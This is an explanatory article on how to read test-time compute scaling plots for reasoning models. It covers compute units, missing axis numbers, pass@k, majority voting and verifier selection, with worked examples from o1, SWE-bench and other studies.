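# How to read test-time compute scaling plots for reasoning models

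## What a test-time compute scaling plot shows

A test-time compute scaling plot shows how an AI model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, changes as the model uses more computation on each question. Test-time compute, often called inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer questions. Training compute is the computation used to build the model beforehand. The horizontal axis shows test-time compute and the vertical axis shows the score. Each point usually comes from one run through the benchmark at one setting.

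This type of plot became famous in September 2024, when OpenAI used it to announce o1, its first reasoning model. Developers still publish such plots with new models. People use them to judge how capable a model is, what that capability costs and how much further it might improve. The answers depend heavily on details that a chart can leave out.

### Reasoning models and tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 10,000-token response is about 7,500 words. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the network, so the length of a response is a fair first measure of the computation used. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) says that generating 8,000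 tokens takes 16 times as much computation as generating 500.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The research group Epoch AI describes two main training stages: pre-training on a huge volume of human text, then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts difficult problems and gets feedback on its solutions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, reports that reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when the current one fails. Users often see little of the chain of thought. OpenAI hides o1's raw chain of thought and shows a summary, but still bills for the hidden tokens, which can number in the thousands for a two-line answer.

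Writing more can help a model even though its internal settings stay the same, partly because of the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer computes each token by passing data through a fixed stack of layers, and the number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out one after another. A long calculation may need more steps than that. But once the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes input to the next pass, so the chain of thought works as scratch paper.

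*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision can solve only problems in a small class called AC⁰, roughly those that a very shallow circuit can solve in parallel. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. The theorem concerns what some suitably built transformer could compute, and doesn't guarantee that a given trained model will find the right steps. But the practical effect can be large. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on school mathematics problems in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% when it wrote out its working, and 5.2% after researchers had trained it to answer directly.

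Making more attempts also helps because models normally choose each token partly at random. Two attempts at the same question can come out differently, so a model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its fifth. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to recognise a correct answer among them.

Many developers let the user limit how much of this computation the model can use. This limit is called the budget, and it can be set in units such as tokens, attempts or dollars. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) introduced a budget for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and stressed that the setting gives the same model more time rather than switching to a different one. Newer models often have extended reasoning on by default, and Anthropic's developer documentation lists this as the case for Claude 5 and later models.

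### Three ways to spend the compute

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the methods using a tree. The question is the root, each possible next token is a branch, and each finished response is a leaf at the end of a path. A system can spend extra computation on one path, on many complete paths, or on choosing among unfinished paths.

Using test-time compute on one path means generating a longer chain of thought. A model may lengthen the chain itself when the budget allows, or software may force it to. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes *budget forcing*, a very simple form of such control, for a model named s1-32B. To extend the reasoning, the software suppresses the marker that would end it and appends the word "Wait". To cut the reasoning short, it inserts the marker at the chosen limit, and the model has to answer from its reasoning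 so far. Putting all the extra work into a single attempt is easy to organise, but a misunderstanding in the first line stays in the chain unless the model later notices and revises it.

The system can run the model on the same question many separate times, perhaps 64, and then choose one answer from the finished responses. It can take the most frequent answer (a majority vote), choose an answer that passes a test, or have a second model score each response and keep the best. No attempt can build on another, because the system compares them only after they finish. But they can run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait 64 times as long.

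Search over partial solutions sits between these. The system keeps several unfinished attempts open, scores each one, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. In *beam search*, for instance, it repeatedly extends all the open attempts by a step and keeps only the K best, until some of them finish. With good scores, the system drops hopeless attempts early and uses its computation on better ones. But if bad scores make it drop every unfinished attempt that could have led to the right answer, more computation on the survivors won't recover that answer.

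Real systems mix the methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, when Anthropic used the equivalent of 256 separate attempts, allowed each up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, and had a scoring model choose among them. That allows roughly 16 million tokens per question, although the model generally stops well short of the limit. On a chart, the label "test-time compute" could refer to all of this or to one model writing one longer answer.

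### The curve and its definition

Hariri and colleagues define the curve as the expected score at each budget. In slightly simplified notation:

G(B) = E[ U(x, o(x, B, ξ)) ]

Here x is a question drawn from the type of task under test, and B is the budget. The system returns the answer o(x, B, ξ) when its operations can use at most B in total, and ξ is the random choices it makes along the way. U is the value of that answer, which on most reasoning benchmarks is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. E averages over questions and random choices. So if a system would answer 60% of such questions correctly with 1,000 tokens each, G(1,000) is 0.6. A real plot shows estimates of G at a few budgets, based on a limited number of questions.

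The curve describes the whole system, including the prompt, the method of choosing among attempts and the rule for stopping, so one model can have many curves. Its shape also depends on the set of questions. The curve is flat if the questions are so easy that the model gets them right at any budget, or all so hard that extra work hardly ever leads to a correct answer.

The definition doesn't require G to rise with B. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 to each of 120 competition mathematics questions. A single response was correct 75.56% of the time. Choosing from all 80 the response whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average lowered accuracy to 65.83%, even though the extra responses included more correct answers. A majority vote over the same responses gave 78.33%, so the loss came from the selection rule.

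Accuracy can also fall when a single chain becomes too long. Zhou and colleagues used budget forcing on a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On 60 competition problems, accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. That drop equals about half a problem, so it is very weak evidence of a decline. The evidence is somewhat stronger on 198 GPQA questions, where accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

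*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) examines how such losses happen. The researchers cut off the reasoning of several models, most of which handle images as well as text, at successive points and forced an answer at each one. Models often had the right answer early on and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average across the image-and-text benchmarks. That figure is an upper limit on what better stopping could gain, because knowing when to stop would require the answer key and some of the early correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

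### OpenAI's o1 chart

The chart that popularized test-time compute scaling plots consists of two scatter plots side by side. Both show o1's accuracy on AIME on the vertical axis, measured as pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt is correct. The horizontal axis shows train-time compute in the left plot and test-time compute in the right. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. In both plots, accuracy rises with compute.

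AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour exam that the Mathematical Association of America gives to top scorers from an earlier round as a step towards selecting the national Olympiad team. It has 15 questions, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark the answers without judging the working, and a blind guess is right only about one time in a thousand. OpenAI reported in a post that o1 averaged 11.1 questions out of 15 on the 2024 papers with a single attempt at each, against 1.8 for its earlier model GPT-4o. Unless otherwise stated, the o1 scores in that post used the maximum test-time compute setting, so they belong at the right-hand end of a test-time curve.

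On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplying compute by the same factor, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary axis. The distance from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens is the same as from 10,000 to 100,000, though the first interval adds 9,000 tokens and the second adds 90,000. If a model gains 10 points over each interval, its results form a straight line, but the second 10 points require ten times as many additional tokens as the first.

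The compute axis on the o1 chart has no numbers, so readers can see that scores rose with compute but not how much compute was used. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, reads each panel as covering about a hundredfold range of compute.

Only the right-hand panel is a test-time compute scaling plot. It shows a trained model doing different amounts of work on each question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares the difference between the panels to two ways of getting better work from employees, which are training them for more years before they start and giving them more time for each task. The left panel corresponds to the extra training. Its dots almost certainly represent different stages of o1's development, each with different internal settings, and its compute axis probably covers only the reinforcement learning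 stage. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion about the axis of a similar chart that OpenAI showed later, at the launch of o1's successor, o3. If that axis had covered all training compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pre-training unfinished, and a model with so little training would be very unlikely to score 25%, the lowest result on the chart.

Confusing the panels leads to mistakes about cost, because a developer pays for training once, but longer answers add to the cost of every question. The effects in the two panels also aren't fully separate. Ord argues that reinforcement learning raises scores largely by helping a model make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. If OpenAI let the model write as much as it liked at each stage of training, some of the rise in the left panel may come from longer answers.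 OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether it held their length constant. Raschka, in *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference*, adds that the side-by-side layout makes training and test-time compute look like alternatives, when developers normally combine them.

### The order of the checks

A test-time compute scaling plot is easiest to read in a fixed order, because the later checks depend on the earlier ones. The first check is the horizontal axis: its unit, its range and whether it has numbers at all. The second is the vertical axis, because the same 80% could be the accuracy of single attempts, the share of questions where at least one of many attempts was right, or the accuracy of answers picked by some rule. Once both axes are clear, the reader can interpret the slope, including what follows from a straight line and what can be learned about a model's abilities from a curve that counts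 any correct attempt. Next come the dollar cost of each point and the comparison between models, which is fair only where they ran at the same budgets. The two ends of the curve and the error bars come last, when it is clear which claim depends on them.

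## Reading the compute axis: units, missing numbers and range

Hariri and colleagues require every budget to have a declared unit, and they report resources separately when they can't sensibly be added together, such as tokens and waiting time. Many published plots are less strict. The unit matters because the same runs can produce a steep curve in one unit and a shallow one in another.

### The units in use

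Output tokens are easy to count and cover both the reasoning and the final answer, but not the input, which includes the question and anything the model reads along the way. The input hardly matters on a short maths problem, but an agent working through a large collection of files may read far more than it writes. The compute and price per token also vary between models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The token count fell nearly ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive.

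Floating-point operations, or FLOPs, are single steps of arithmetic, and counting them takes the size of the model into account. The usual estimate is 2 × P × T, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and T is the number of tokens. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) applies this rule to both input and output tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, P covers only the active part. Outsiders can't calculate this estimate for most commercial models because developers rarely publish P.

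Some plots count samples, meaning separate attempts at the question. Samples are as good a unit as FLOPs when the model and task stay fixed and the attempts are similar in length, according to *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026). Doubling the attempts then doubles the FLOPs. This no longer holds when a system also uses computation to choose an answer. Hariri and colleagues point out that some methods compare every pair of answers, and 80 answers make 3,160 pairs. In their own plots for recent mathematics competitions, the axis counts candidate answers and, as they state, excludes the second model call that scores each one.

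Time is often what users care about most. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) treats waiting time and token use as separate budgets, and describes earlier work as considering only tokens. Developers now also advertise how many minutes a task takes. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from a simulation of delays. Time also depends on the servers and surrounding software as well as the model, and OpenAI sped up that software at the same launch.

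Effort settings such as "low" and "high" aren't quantities. Anthropic describes its effort setting as a control on how many tokens Claude spends, and elsewhere calls it a "behavioral signal". According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the setting also affects how many files the model reads, how much it checks and how far it continues before consulting the user. The step from low to medium may not be equal to the step from medium to high, so the slope of a chart that spaces these labels evenly isn't meaningful.

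### How a change of unit reshapes the curve

The 2 × P × T rule leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of a transformer that relates each new token to all earlier ones. Each token has more predecessors than the last, so total attention compute grows roughly with the square of the sequence length.

A system can write 32,000 tokens on a question as one long chain or as eight separate attempts of 4,000 tokens each. Both appear at the same place on a token axis. But the long chain requires eight times as much attention computation, because that computation grows with the square of the length, and 32,000² is eight times 8 × 4,000². The eight attempts also finish in roughly an eighth of the time if the hardware can run them all at once. So the long chain appears either level with the eight attempts or much further along the axis, depending on the axis's unit.

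The unit also changes the slope of a single method's curve. Suppose a model gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in chain length. Where attention accounts for most of the compute, ten times as many tokens means a hundred times as many FLOPs, so the same gain becomes 5 points per tenfold increase in FLOPs. For short chains, the two slopes are about equal. The same results can therefore form a straight line when plotted against tokens and a curve that flattens as chains get longer when plotted against FLOPs.

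Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, found that a change of unit can even change which model looks best. They tested models from the Qwen3 family, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, on the 2024 AIME. They plotted the results first in FLOPs and then in a measure that adds the cost of fetching data from memory. A model stores data about every earlier token and has to fetch it again for each new one, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Leaving out the terms for the length of the question, their cost formula is:

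C = 2NPL + (r + I)NDL²

N is the number of attempts, P the number of parameters and L the length of each attempt in tokens. D is the amount of data stored per token, r depends on the model's design, and I reflects how fast the chip calculates compared with how fast it reads memory. The first term is the familiar rule, and the second grows with the square of the length.

When compute was plotted in FLOPs, every model size was the best choice over some meaningful part of the range. With memory included, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones even at accuracies below 40%. Small models lose their advantage because the data they store for each token doesn't shrink in proportion to their size. The 0.6-billion model takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs another 3.5 gigabytes to store 32,000 tokens, while the 32-billion model needs only 8 gigabytes for the same text. The value of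 I comes from one chip, Nvidia's B200, so the ranking could change on a chip with a different balance of speed and memory.

Even "FLOPs" can mean different things, such as all FLOPs or only those used for attention. In *Funnel of Thoughts*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) started 32 attempts at each problem and stopped those whose wording suggested that they were repeating the same reasoning. This cut attention FLOPs by 56%, total FLOPs by 29% and waiting time by 38%. That is a 2.3-fold reduction in attention FLOPs but only a 1.4-fold reduction in total FLOPs. The paper states which measure it uses each time, but a reader couldn't tell from an axis labelled only "FLOPs".

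### Requested, permitted and spent tokens

A token axis can show how many tokens the user requested, the software permitted, or the model used, but only the last measures compute.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, prompted Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning to a given length on school mathematics problems. The model used 433 tokens on average when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Accuracy hardly changed, at 92.0% and 89.3%. The requested length quadrupled, but the model did only 1.7 times as much reasoning. A plot of accuracy against requested tokens would therefore exaggerate the range tested, and could be misread as evidence that four times as much reasoning doesn't help.

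A hard limit causes a different problem, because accuracy then also depends on whether the model has room to finish its response. Using the same model and type of problem, but with the separate reasoning mode off, Verma raised the maximum response length from 256 to 512 tokens, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 92.0%. The lower limit cut off 59% of responses, compared with 3% at the higher one. Much of the 40-point gain came from letting the model reach its answer, so the gain overstates the value of extra reasoning.

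Commercial controls vary in the same way. AWS's *Extended thinking* describes the thinking budget for Claude models as a target rather than a strict limit. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes a newer setup where users set no thinking budget, only a hard cap on reasoning and answer combined. A plot for any of these models needs to show the measured amount of thinking at each point.

Measured compute use is normally an average over questions, so a point at 10,000 tokens may combine many short successes with a few very long failures. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that 97% of the models they evaluated spent more compute on wrong answers than on right ones.

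### Hugh Zhang's reconstruction of the o1 chart

In September 2024 the researcher Hugh Zhang tried to rebuild OpenAI's chart with numbers on the axis. He used the public API for o1-mini, a smaller model in the o1 family, and asked it to reason for a set number of tokens. The reasoning was hidden, but he could work out its length from the bill. The model used about eight times as many tokens as he requested.

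On a logarithmic axis, a constant factor of eight moves every point right by about 0.9 of a tenfold interval, without changing the curve's shape or slope. The token counts are still badly wrong, because a point labelled 2,000 tokens used about 16,000. In Verma's test, the ratio of spent to requested tokens varied from point to point, so the slope would be wrong too.

Zhang could get only about 16,000 tokens out of a single chain. To go further, he ran the model repeatedly on each question and took a majority vote, counting the tokens from all the attempts. The curve was almost flat in this second part. That is evidence about the limits of voting with o1-mini, but it doesn't show what a single chain of 100,000 tokens would have achieved.

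Zhang's curve therefore joins two methods, and a reader who saw only the line could mistake the limit of one for the limit of both. Readers also can't use it to fill in the missing numbers for o1, which is a different model from the one Zhang tested. OpenAI's chart shows the accuracy of single attempts, so it has no equivalent of the voting part of Zhang's curve.

A model's maximum response length can help reveal a join of this kind. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens. If a plot for that model has a point at a million output tokens per question, the system must have combined several responses, and the caption should explain how.

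### Points per tenfold and points per doubling

With numbers on the axis, two points are enough to calculate a slope. If the score rises from S₁ to S₂ as compute rises from C₁ to C₂, then:

points per tenfold = (S₂ − S₁) / log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

Multiplying the result by 0.301 gives points per doubling. A point that looks halfway between 1,000 and 10,000 on a logarithmic axis is at about 3,160, not 5,500.

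*GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, provides data for a worked example. The score is the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and the token counts are totals across all of them.

| Effort setting | Score | Output tokens (millions) | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 6 |
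| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 200 |

From low to max, the score rises 14 points while tokens rise 5.3-fold. The base-10 logarithm of 5.3 is about 0.72, so the average slope is about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens, or 6 per doubling. The slope drops sharply, from 36 points per tenfold between low and medium to about 6 between high and max. Because the page gives scores as whole numbers, that last slope could be anywhere between about 3 and 9.

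The choice of time measure makes a large difference. From low to max, minutes per task rise about sixfold, while the wait before the answer starts rises 65-fold. Minutes per task can also change when the model doesn't. In the table, the score gain per tenfold increase in time rises from 27 points between low and medium to 36 between medium and high, as if returns were increasing. Another version of the Artificial Analysis page has the same scores but times of 3.6, 6.9 and 9.8 minutes for those three settings. In that version the gain falls from 32 points to 20, because the service was producing text more slowly at the high setting.

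### What missing numbers hide

When the compute axis has no numbers, readers can still see whether a curve rises steadily, bends or flattens. If the tick marks remain, readers can often recover the range, because the marks bunch together before each power of ten. Ord puts o1's score at roughly 20% at the low end of the test-time compute range and 80% at the high end, where compute is a hundred times greater. That is a slope of 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, or 9 per doubling. Epoch AI is cautious about drawing conclusions from such slopes, because the chart has few points and outsiders don't know the details behind it.

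Without numbers on the compute axis, readers can't tell where it starts. A hundredfold range could run from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, or from 100,000 to 10 million, and the curve would look the same. Readers therefore can't tell how much compute any score required. If the unit is missing as well, even the slope is ambiguous, because 30 points per tenfold increase in FLOPs could mean up to 60 points per tenfold increase in tokens where attention accounts for most of the compute.

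Forethought complains that this secrecy makes it hard to judge whether o1 does better than brute force, which means running a model many times and keeping the best result. It argues that developers should show brute-force and human results for comparison, or at least test old and new models over overlapping ranges of compute. It suggests that a developer that does neither may not want readers to know how well its method scales.

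OpenAI may also have left out the numbers to avoid helping competitors. Its post doesn't explain the omission, but OpenAI lists competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's raw chain of thought. If the axis were numbered in FLOPs, a rival could estimate the token count from bills, divide the FLOPs by twice that count, and get a rough figure for the model's active parameters. OpenAI still keeps that figure secret for GPT-6 Astra. If the axis were numbered in tokens, then even before o1 was on sale, rivals could have seen roughly how much work its best scores took. OpenAI had released only an early version, o1-preview, at that point.

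A company could have these motives whether its costs were high or low, so a blank axis isn't evidence that the costs were high or that the model is efficient. A developer that wants to keep its absolute figures private could name the unit and label the axis 1×, 10× and 100×. Readers could then calculate the slope and range exactly without learning the model's size or the cost of each answer.

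## Reading the score axis: one attempt, any correct attempt, or a chosen answer

After the compute axis, the reader should check what the vertical axis counts as a success. If a model attempts every benchmark question 64 times, a researcher can calculate four different scores from the same responses. These scores can differ by more than 50 points, and "accuracy" could describe any of them.

### Four scores from one set of attempts

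If a model makes n attempts at a question and c of them are correct, its estimated pass@1 on that question is c/n. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all questions. Making 64 attempts instead of one gives a steadier estimate of the accuracy a user can expect from asking once, but it doesn't raise pass@1.

Pass@k, or coverage, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of being correct, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p exactly, so it is tempting to put c/n in its place. On average that gives too low a result, because an unlucky run lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky run raises it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, avoid the problem with an estimator that Mark Chen and colleagues used in 2021 to test code-writing models:

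pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only wrong answers. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts, 3 of them correct, and a researcher wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of those groups contain no correct attempt. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%, whereas putting 3/10 into the simpler formula gives 83.2%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repeats of the experiment, because each group of five is a fair sample of five attempts. It works only when k is no larger than n, so if a researcher made 64 attempts per question, a point at pass@1,000 is an extrapolation.

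The calculation has to treat each question separately and then average the results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how large the error can be if it doesn't. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, its coverage with 10 attempts would be 96%. Its actual coverage is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

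Charts often write the accuracy of a majority vote among k attempts as cons@k, for "consensus":

cons@k = P(a* is correct), where a* is the answer a with the largest count of attempts i such that aᵢ = a

The winning answer needs more votes than any other, but not a majority. Software has to recognise that answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 match, so voting suits short final answers much better than essays or programs. Hariri and colleagues also require researchers to state how they break ties and what the system returns when no attempt contains a valid answer.

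Selected accuracy is the chance that the one answer a verifier picks from k attempts is correct. The verifier may be a set of software tests, a language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which is a model trained to score responses. "Best-of-N" usually means taking the response with the highest score out of N. Iyengar splits selected accuracy into two factors:

selected accuracy = P(at least one attempt is correct) × P(the verifier picks a correct one, given that there is one)

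The first factor is coverage, so selected accuracy can never exceed coverage for the same attempts. The same limit applies to a vote.

Researchers need the answer key to measure any of these scores, but only some of the scores come from answers that a user could have obtained without the key.

| Score | What counts as a success | Could a user get this result without the answer key? |
|---|---|---|
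| pass@1 | A single attempt is correct | Yes |
| pass@k (coverage) | At least one of k attempts is correct | Only with an exact checker |
| cons@k (majority vote) | The most common of k answers is correct | Yes, if software can match the answers |
| Selected accuracy | The answer that a verifier picks is correct | Yes, if the verifier doesn't use the key |

Coverage gives a model full credit if any one of 64 conflicting answers is right, but a user who has to hand in one answer still doesn't know which to choose. Formal mathematics is the main exception. A proof checker for a language such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a user can generate attempts until one passes and achieve the coverage score in practice. Some UK AI Security Institute tests have used oracle feedback, in which the testing software checks a model's submission against the answer key and reports to the model whether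 it was right. This has the same drawback that coverage has on ordinary tasks.

### When voting hurts and when it helps

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%. The other 30% are spread over many different wrong answers. With 64 attempts, the chance that every attempt is wrong is 0.7⁶⁴, about one in 8 billion, so coverage is practically 100%.

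Out of 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 19 votes on average and the popular wrong answer about 26. Random variation still lets the right answer win about 17% of the time if the system breaks ties at random, but a single attempt is right 30% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the average counts are 300 and 400, and the right answer almost never wins because random variation rarely closes so wide a gap.

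On a second question, the model is also right in 30% of its attempts, but the other 70% are spread evenly over seven wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 10% of the votes, so the right answer wins comfortably.

| Attempts | Coverage on either question | Vote when one wrong answer has 40% | Vote when seven wrong answers have 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 64 | Over 99.99% | 17% | 97% |
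| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

The two questions have the same pass@1 and the same coverage at every budget, so neither score is enough to predict the result of a vote, which depends on whether the model's wrong attempts give the same answer.

With enough attempts, the vote on each question settles on the answer the model gives most often. A voting curve for a whole benchmark therefore levels off at the share of questions where that answer is right, although coverage may still be climbing. The curve can also rise and then fall, because the vote becomes reliable after a few attempts on easy questions but keeps getting worse on questions with a popular wrong answer. As Iyengar notes, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that the mix of easy and hard questions can produce this shape.

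A strong verifier can pick out a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out. On the first question above, a perfect verifier would raise the 17% to almost 100%. But a poor scoring rule can do worse than a single attempt, as Hariri and colleagues found when they chose the response to which the model had assigned the highest probability.

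### OpenAI's scores for o1

OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt per question, 83% (12.5 of 15 questions) with a majority vote of 64 attempts, and 93% (13.9 of 15) when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 attempts.

All three scores come from the same model, but they don't lie on one scaling curve. Going from one attempt to a vote of 64 gained about 9 points for 64 times as much generation, or 5 points per tenfold increase. Ord's reading of the o1 chart gives about 30 points per tenfold increase for single attempts with longer reasoning. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the model was already near the top of its range when voting was added. The move from 83% to 93% changed both the number of attempts and the way of choosing among them, so we can't tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

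The first sentence of OpenAI's announcement says that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US" on this exam. The announcement later ties that ranking to the score of 13.9, which required sampling 1,000 attempts per question and choosing among them with a separate scoring function. The system could submit one set of answers, as a student does, so the score isn't a form of coverage. But a user who asked o1 each question once would have got about 11 right.

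OpenAI's table of results also shows how much the gain from voting varies. On AIME, a vote over 64 answers raised the early version o1-preview from 44.6% to 56.7%, and GPT-4o from 9.3% to 13.4%. On GPQA it raised o1 only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and on the biology questions within GPQA the vote scored 68.4%, slightly below the 69.2% for a single attempt. A drop that small could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the 9-point gain that o1 got from voting on AIME.

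The same announcement covers the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with further training in programming. It had ten hours for six problems and could make 50 submissions per problem, the same limits as human contestants. For each problem, it generated many programs and chose 50 to submit, using the contest's public test cases, model-written test cases, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection method added about 57 points.

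When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold, with no selection strategy. The gain came from the contest's grader marking 200 times as many submissions, not from the model getting better at recognising its correct programs. The 362 is close to a coverage score, because it shows that the model could write programs worth a gold medal somewhere among 10,000 tries. The model scored 213 under the rules that the human medallists had to follow, and even that isn't a single-attempt score, because those rules allow 50 submissions per problem.

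### Coverage can leave the chosen answer far behind

Two months before the o1 announcement, Brown and colleagues published the study that made coverage curves popular. They had models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and found that coverage kept rising across five sets of mathematics and programming tasks. In one of these, SWE-bench Lite, a model must fix real faults reported by users of open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

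That comparison is between pass@250 and pass@1. Brown and colleagues argue that the gain is usable because software tests can check each attempt automatically. This is fair when the user has the tests, but the tests SWE-bench uses for scoring come from the fix the software's developers eventually made. A programmer with an unfixed bug usually has no such tests, so they can't tell which of 250 proposed fixes is correct.

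The tests also misgrade some answers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had "flaky" tests, which can pass and fail the same code on different runs, so more attempts mean more chances of a lucky pass. Removing those problems hardly changed the results, so lucky passes don't explain the jump to 56%. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests instead rejected some solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct. This happened on 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues could check.

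On mathematics questions, where no tests exist to check answers, the gap between coverage and the accuracy of chosen answers grew large. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH and tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The paper says in one place that such methods level off at around 100 attempts and in another that they level off after several hundred. Either way, most of the 10,000 attempts did little to improve the answer a user would have received.

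Brown and colleagues checked whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses by reading 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. More than 90% were sound. Of the 15 chains from problems that the model solved no more than 10% of the time, 11 were sound, and three of the other four belonged to a problem with a mistake in its answer key. So on these problems the correct attempts contained evidence that a better verifier could have used, and the flat selection curve reflects weak selection methods more than coverage inflated by lucky guesses. However, the check covers much easier problems than those in MATH.

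In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, then built a system that had to choose one repair for each issue. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, whose issues human reviewers had judged solvable. For each issue, the system wrote 10 candidate repairs, each with its own test. It ran every test on every repair and kept the three repairs that passed the most tests. A model then wrote further tests to tell those three apart and picked one.

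At least one of the 10 repairs was correct for 69.8% of the issues. The system's chosen repair was correct for 57.4%, and a random choice would have been correct for 45.8%. Selection therefore recovered about half of the 24 points between choosing at random and choosing perfectly. OpenAI's o3 had a reported score of 71.7%, 14 points above the system's 57.4%, but the 69.8% coverage figure alone would make the two look nearly level.

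Ehrlich and colleagues also pooled their system's repairs with those of four leading competitors. Coverage rose to 80.8%, well above o3's score, though they note that the two figures aren't directly comparable because o3's is pass@1 and theirs is pass@5. The chosen repair was correct for only 66.2% of issues. A random choice from this pool would have scored 60.9%, so selection here recovered only about a quarter of the available gain.

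Two ways of using compute can have the same coverage but differ in how often the answer a user receives is correct. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that generating many candidates makes it harder to choose one, while a single long attempt leaves nothing to choose between. In their tests, several mixes of longer attempts and more attempts cost about the same and had similar coverage. These mixes would look equally good on a coverage plot, although a user might get quite different results from them.

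### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

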